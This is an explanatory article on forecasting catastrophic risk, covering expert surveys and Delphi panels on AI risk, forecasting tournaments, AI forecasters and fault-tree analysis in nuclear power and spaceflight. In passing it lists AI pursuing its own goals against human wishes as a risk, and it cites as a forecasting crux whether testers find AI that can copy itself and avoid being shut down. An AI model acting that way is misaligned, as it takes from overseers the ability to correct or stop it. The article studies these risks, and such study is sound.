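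If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job, so the forecast date for jobs shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. In the latest survey it is 56 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording and definition probably contribute. Perhaps "tasks" makes people think of software and "occupations" makes them think of nurses and judges. The choice of question changes the forecast by far more than the five-year shift between the last two surveys.

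AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have used unreleased models, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

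A low response rate can skew the results if people who worry about AI are more likely to reply. In the fourth survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or more. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to give such a high figure, the share among everyone invited would be only about 28%. The 2023 organisers found that most of the groups they compared replied at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but they couldn't observe how worried the non-respondents were.

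### How wording changes estimates of extinction

The fourth survey asked for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Opinion may have shifted much less than the medians suggest, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say at least 10%. In the 2023 survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% already gave more than 10%, depending on the wording, according to a passage quoted in Felton (2024), *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

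*2022 ai expert survey results* reports inconsistent medians for two questions that named extinction explicitly. The median probability was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, but 5% for the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind. The second question includes every case covered by the first, so its probability can't be lower. At least one of the medians must therefore be a poor guide to what researchers would believe if they considered both questions together.

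Extinction looks much less prominent when surveys ask open-ended questions. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about existing problems. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

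Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A question can suggest that its subject is worth taking seriously, but asking only open questions would hide small probabilities of enormous harm, because people list what worries them most. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but poor evidence that the chance is 10% rather than 3% or 20%.

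### A Delphi study of 24 risks

An estimate for "AI" as a whole doesn't show which dangers people have in mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 separate risks. Of the 826 people they invited by email and through referrals, 163 completed the survey. Other participants joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. They rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of self-declared experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

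The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. In later rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers, other participants' comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The form already showed their own earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. Stable answers in a study like this are therefore weak evidence that the experts held them firmly.

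The experts considered one future in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and another in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe by late 2030.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
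| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks were each given at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more. They point out that the same disaster could count under several headings. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

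The definition of catastrophe also makes these figures hard to interpret. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or "authoritarian lock-in". If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Steady losses might also qualify. One participant doubted that practical safeguards could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. Such losses would be serious, but most readers will take "21% chance of catastrophe" to mean something much worse.

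The study is more useful for comparing risks than for establishing how likely each one is. Even the comparisons need care, because different groups rated different risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only 20th by severity among the people who claimed expertise in it.

### Replacing the panel with language models

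Lorenz and Fritz tried to make Delphi cheaper by giving every role to a language model. Five copies of a model act as different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy summarises their answers, and the five then revise their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the specialists' estimates on three sets of hacking tasks for which they knew various AI agents' success rates. They withheld one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and an average error of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the names of the agents and tasks were hidden, the correlation disappeared or weakened greatly, so the models were evidently using relevant knowledge.

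This impressive result doesn't validate estimates of risks nobody can observe. The panels had results from similar agents to guide them, but there are no comparable results for an unprecedented catastrophe. On one set of tasks, the largest error came when the withheld agent had done better than every agent the panel had seen. An error of 5 percentage points is also tolerable when the true rate is 50% but far too large when it is 0.1%. A high correlation wouldn't rule out such errors, because estimates that are all ten times too high can still correlate perfectly with the true rates.

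Agreement with human experts doesn't validate a language model's estimates. In one comparison, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of a human panel by an average of 5 points, while two human panels differed by 16.6. But nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, and the models have learned from much of the same literature as the experts. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove such estimates correct.

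Five copies of one model don't provide five independent expert judgements. In the ransomware study, different personas using the same model ended up only 0.5 points apart on average, while the same persona run on different models differed by 4.4 points.

Language models may be more useful for testing questions before people answer them. In the ransomware study, both model panels gave much lower ransom figures than the human experts. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. According to their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two to get $165,000 per attack, though the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates moved to within 6% of the human ones.

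### Shared errors and private knowledge

Human experts sometimes know things that aren't in the written evidence. In another study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, experts judged how much an AI model would help a malware developer, based on the difficulty of a hacking task the model could solve. One task had taken people a long time to solve, but the human experts noticed that it was technically easier than the solving time suggested. They put the developer's chance of success at 30% to 39%, while the language models' estimates were 51% to 61%. A participant in Saeri and colleagues' study observed that many software developers simply switch on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust it to work. A risk model that counted this safeguard as a careful independent check would underestimate the risk, and its builder might never learn why without asking someone who had seen the safeguard used.

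Experts in the same field share teachers, papers and assumptions, so they can all make the same mistake. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 272 experts removes only as much error as averaging about three independent ones. Inviting another 272 would hardly help. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, but this reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the chance that the whole field is wrong.

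Conflicts of interest are harder to correct because they can bias answers in either direction. An employee of an AI company may play down dangers that could lead to regulation, or exaggerate them because they make its products sound powerful. A safety researcher may find it easier to raise money if the risk looks large. Of the participants in Saeri and colleagues' study who named an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it didn't influence the results. Organisers can publish answers separately for each type of employer, which would show whether the groups disagree but not which is right.

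Outsiders can visit a few companies to check an expert's claim that developers leave a safeguard on its default settings, but they have no comparable way to check her estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues chose their panel for its knowledge of AI risks rather than its forecasting record. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

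## Forecasting tournaments and scored panels

Superforecasters earn their title by doing well on questions that are soon resolved. In a forecasting tournament, the organiser writes questions with exact terms and a closing date, such as whether a particular country will test a nuclear weapon before 1 January. People give probabilities and revise them as news arrives. After the closing date, the organiser grades the forecasts with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

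Prizes can discourage forecasters from reporting what they believe. If only the winner is paid, a forecaster who thinks each event is 80% likely may do better to say 100% every time and hope for a lucky run, because a good score won't beat hundreds of rivals. Dividing the prize money in proportion to points weakens the incentive to exaggerate.

### Selecting and combining forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters in tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded in the 2010s. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that superforecasters are only about 1.5% of entrants, who are already an unusually interested group. The superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for ordinary forecasters (lower is better). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*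 cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Combining forecasts usually improves them, because individual errors partly cancel out. Tetlock's group gave extra weight to the best forecasters and also "extremized" the average, moving it further from 50%, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock. If everyone says about 66%, the true chance is probably higher, since each person may be giving a cautious estimate based on only part of the evidence. One way to extremize is to square the odds, which turns 66% into 79%. The same rule turns 1% into 0.01%, so a correction that helps with elections could lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe a hundredfold.

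The choice between median and mean also matters more for rare events. If nine people give a disaster a 0.1% chance and a tenth person gives it 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%. The tenth person either knows something important or is badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, began a tournament on threats to human survival. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast and argued until the end of October.

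*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament with four stages. Participants first made private forecasts. Superforecasters then debated with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated again and made new forecasts. Finally, participants could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave experts a reason to share what they knew.

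The median expert gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead them to agree. Two people who trusted each other's judgement equally might have met near 1%. Karger and colleagues find the lack of agreement less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong.

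Waiting won't settle the disagreement soon, since both groups' figures make extinction within the next decade very unlikely.

### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers couldn't check forecasts for 2100 against outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring to reward effort on those questions. Each participant predicts the median forecast of other participants and earns more the closer she gets. If she thinks the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer is to study the question herself. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as all the forecasts are in.

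Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, which isn't always the same as accuracy. Suppose every member of a group privately believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to say 1%. If they all predict 1%, they all get perfect scores, and the group appears to agree on a figure that none of them believes. An organiser can ask separately for people's own beliefs, but the reward doesn't apply to those answers. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

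### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, and the experts had come closer. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
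|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If the questions were independent, the results would shift an observer's odds towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. A single question would shift them by a factor of between 2 and 4. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI progress, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

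The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may simply expect technology to move quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

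Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast did slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

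### What would change people's minds

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a narrower subject. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and discussion, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their minds. Existential catastrophe here includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

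Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would most change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, because they put more faith in demonstrations than in theory, while several years without such a finding would reassure the concerned group somewhat.

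Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. A consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to a question to raise or lower her forecast on average. Suppose she gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks a test is equally likely to give a worrying or a reassuring result. If a worrying result would raise her forecast to 25%, a reassuring one must lower it to 15%. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

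The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The sceptics would pay more attention to new lethal technologies or to AI systems that harmed people while seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much about the danger from AI's near-term economic effects.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about far more than is apparent from the headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI will replace people as the main influence on the future was 2045,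 while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics mostly doubted that disaster would come this century.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many animals that died out after humans arrived. A commenter on the institute's post notes that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Starting points like these can largely determine the answer. For example, a catastrophe that requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of 3%, but if survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 41%.

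The study, which later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), had only 22 participants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, funded the study and helped recruit the concerned group, so this group may not represent AI experts in general.

### The LEAP panel

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members of the public answer the same questions. Unlike a one-off survey, the panel lets researchers compare forecasts with later events and see who changes their mind.

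In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four previous leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecasters clearly underestimated the score, but the jump did not amount to five years of general progress in a few weeks.

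The spring 2026 survey asked panellists when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

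These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If we interpolate between the experts' dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Forecasts that use different definitions of general AI aren't comparable. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on when "general AI" will arrive, which requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics could delay that date until long after AI outperforms people at office work. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI leaves out the car but requires the system to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

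Superforecasters are less cautious about AI than they were in 2022. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. Both groups forecast that the longest task AI could complete this reliably at the end of 2026 would take a person about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

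LEAP's next survey, from May and June 2026, covered disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The probabilities were far lower for a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the experts' medians; the overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

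| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The experts think a world with rapid AI progress would be about five times as dangerous by 2050 as one with slow progress. But rapid progress might occur mainly in worlds where countries are already racing one another, and those worlds could be more dangerous at any speed. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths.

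LEAP also shows how easy it is to mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for a probability. In its first survey, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who answers 25% for "rapid" might be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it, or might think there is a 25% chance that everyone will. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

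### AI forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Jeffrey Liang built it in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power, according to Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

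A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so the winner may have been lucky. The contest also covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. But the result fits other evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters to a strong group can make it much worse.

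In July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that the institute runs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. Both tests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns against trusting claims based on past questions, because information about the outcome may leak into the test.

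Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters usually do best by starting with a base rate and adjusting it slightly, but this may work badly for a technology that keeps departing from past trends. However, some experts think that because AI capabilities rise together, several years of misses might amount to one unlucky forecast.

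The institute now asks four leading AI models for the chance of an AI catastrophe of the size used in the LEAP survey. In September their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with the human experts' 2% by 2050. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Even if the models are as accurate as superforecasters on questions about the next few months, they may have no better basis than people for choosing a figure within that range.

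### From a few years to eighty

The 2022 tournament is the most direct attempt to find out whether people who forecast well in the short run agree about long-run danger, and its results suggest that they don't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of extinction.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant despite this result, because the participants were all fairly good and 38 questions measure small differences in skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in their scores reflected skill rather than luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. But even a strong correlation would show only what good short-range forecasters believe about extinction, and they could all be making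 the same mistake.

Researchers have very few old forecasts with which to test long-range skill directly, and Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide the best exception in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, where they checked 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say the results undercut two common beliefs about geopolitical forecasting: that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls the further ahead people look.

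This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but forecasting which countries will build a nuclear bomb is much easier than forecasting extinction. A specialist can do well by knowing which few countries have the money, scientists and motive to build one, and researchers can then compare her answers across many countries. They can't make the same comparison for extinction forecasts because they don't have many civilisations facing advanced AI to study. The study also found that specialist knowledge helped over decades on the nuclear question, which is a reason not to prefer superforecasters automatically.

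*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers are more like an opinion poll than forecasts. That seems too strong, because the participants had proven records or relevant knowledge, gave reasons and faced informed opponents. Still, short-range scores are better for excluding careless forecasters than for choosing between an expert who says 3% and a superforecaster who says 0.38%.

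More evidence will come in 2030, when the next set of tournament questions and most of the cruxes resolve. Researchers might get some sooner by testing AI systems. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast what came next. For example, they could have a model with no information about events after 1950 forecast the next 25 years, and score its forecasts the same day.

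## Fault trees and their record in nuclear power and spaceflight

Engineers often calculate the probability of a disaster from smaller failures that happen often enough to count, instead of asking people how likely the disaster is. Few reactors have melted down, but operators have started emergency pumps many thousands of times and recorded the failures. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, relies on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees.

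### How the trees work

An event tree starts from an initiating failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps fail on one demand in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives a release of radiation once in a million years.

A fault tree runs backward from an accident, or from the failure of one safeguard, to everything that could cause it. Gates show how the causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities if they are small. A pump that fails if its motor breaks (1 in 200) or its valve sticks (1 in 200) fails about once in 100 demands. At an AND gate, every cause must occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the causes are independent.

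The analyst also decides where the tree stops. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises dividing a system into parts for which failure data exist, and warns that the outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is. If the analyst draws that boundary at the plant's fence, a flood from outside won't appear in the tree.

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 demands, and an accident requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, an accident happens once in a million demands. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards treated as independent. If a fire in a shared cable duct disables all three once in 10,000 demands, the accident rate rises to 101 in a million, about a hundred times higher.

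When the cables of three safeguards run through one duct, a single fire can disable all three. Moving one safeguard's cables out of the duct would help a great deal, but adding a fourth safeguard on the same duct would hardly help, because the fire would disable that one too. The analyst also has the least data on the rate of such fires, which matters most. A few hundred tests give a rough failure rate for each safeguard, but measuring the rate of the fire would take tens of thousands.

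The Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 was a common-cause failure of this kind. According to *A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami*, the plant had a wall designed to withstand a 5.7-metre tsunami. Higher waves flooded the diesel generators and electrical switchgear in the basements and the seawater pumps outside. Having several generators offered little protection because the same water could reach them. The National Academies' *Appendix I*, part of an American study of the accident, notes that risk assessments for Japanese plants covered only internal events, so they left out tsunamis.

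### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full analysis of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The project took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975. Some officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

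The study, published in 1975, put the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years on average. Many meltdowns would harm few people, because the containment building might hold the radiation.

According to the NRC history, the study's summary presented these low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. After strong criticism, the NRC appointed a review committee in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that the reviewers had no reason to think the risk estimate itself was too high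 or too low.

If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 might be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 7,000. If it might be wrong by a factor of ten, the range runs from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a regulator might reasonably want stronger safeguards even though the central estimate is the same. The industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study had probably overstated the risk and that, if it had understated it, the error was a factor of less than four.

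In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a stuck valve, and part of its core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had rated a loss of coolant through a small break as more likely than one through a large break, which had been the main concern of designers and regulators. The accident therefore improved the study's reputation, and the nuclear industry began to use the method much more widely.

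But the study had not identified how a small leak would become a meltdown. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame mainly the control room's inadequate instruments, which the study had left out of its estimate of the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to arrive. A later NRC study of five plants, NUREG-1150, lists other problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals and dependencies between systems. It also found new ways for operators to recover from a developing accident, so not all the omissions made the original estimate too low.

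### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the expected number would have been 0.75, and three or more would have had a probability of about 4%.

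The comparison depends on which accidents and reactors are grouped together. The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as occurred if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. It assumes about 4,000 reactor-years for the United States.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
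| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | Just under 15,000 | About 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 18% |

The 0.1% is misleading because the calculation treats the five meltdowns as independent, when three of them happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami. Leaving out Chernobyl is easier to defend, because it was a Soviet reactor of a very different design from the American ones that the Reactor Safety Study analysed. However, operators everywhere make mistakes and rely on shared equipment, and after any accident the owners of other reactors can find some difference that seems to justify not counting it. The worldwide record is fairly good evidence that the prediction was too low for reactors in general, though the American record alone is too short to show much.

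Benjamin and colleagues also note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives an accident rate ten times the prediction. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the published figure. The upper end is less reliable, since a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

They classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk, which leaves one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. On this reading, the study's estimate was roughly right for the accidents it modelled, and its main error was leaving others out. However, one accident is too few to establish a rate, and a tsunami was a "known" risk only in the sense that someone could have included it.

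Manufacturers of newer reactors calculate much lower risks. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana's objections to two such figures. Areva put core damage in its EPR design at once in 1.6 million reactor-years, and Westinghouse put a core melt in its AP1000 at about once in two million. The record of older plants can't directly refute these figures because the new designs have different safeguards, and no fleet is likely to operate long enough to confirm them.

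### The Space Shuttle

NASA made little use of such calculations before 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful Moon landing and return, which discouraged NASA from calculating further probabilities. Its engineers continued to list how each part might fail and how serious the effects would be, but they didn't combine the failures into a probability. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

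The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

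Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, a base rate of about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature solid-fuel rockets and that special care might reduce it to slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets and wrote that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that it was unclear whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

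Managers also misread the evidence from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the boosters' rubber seals, in one case to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed. Managers called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. Each successful flight with damaged seals made the next launch seem safer to them.

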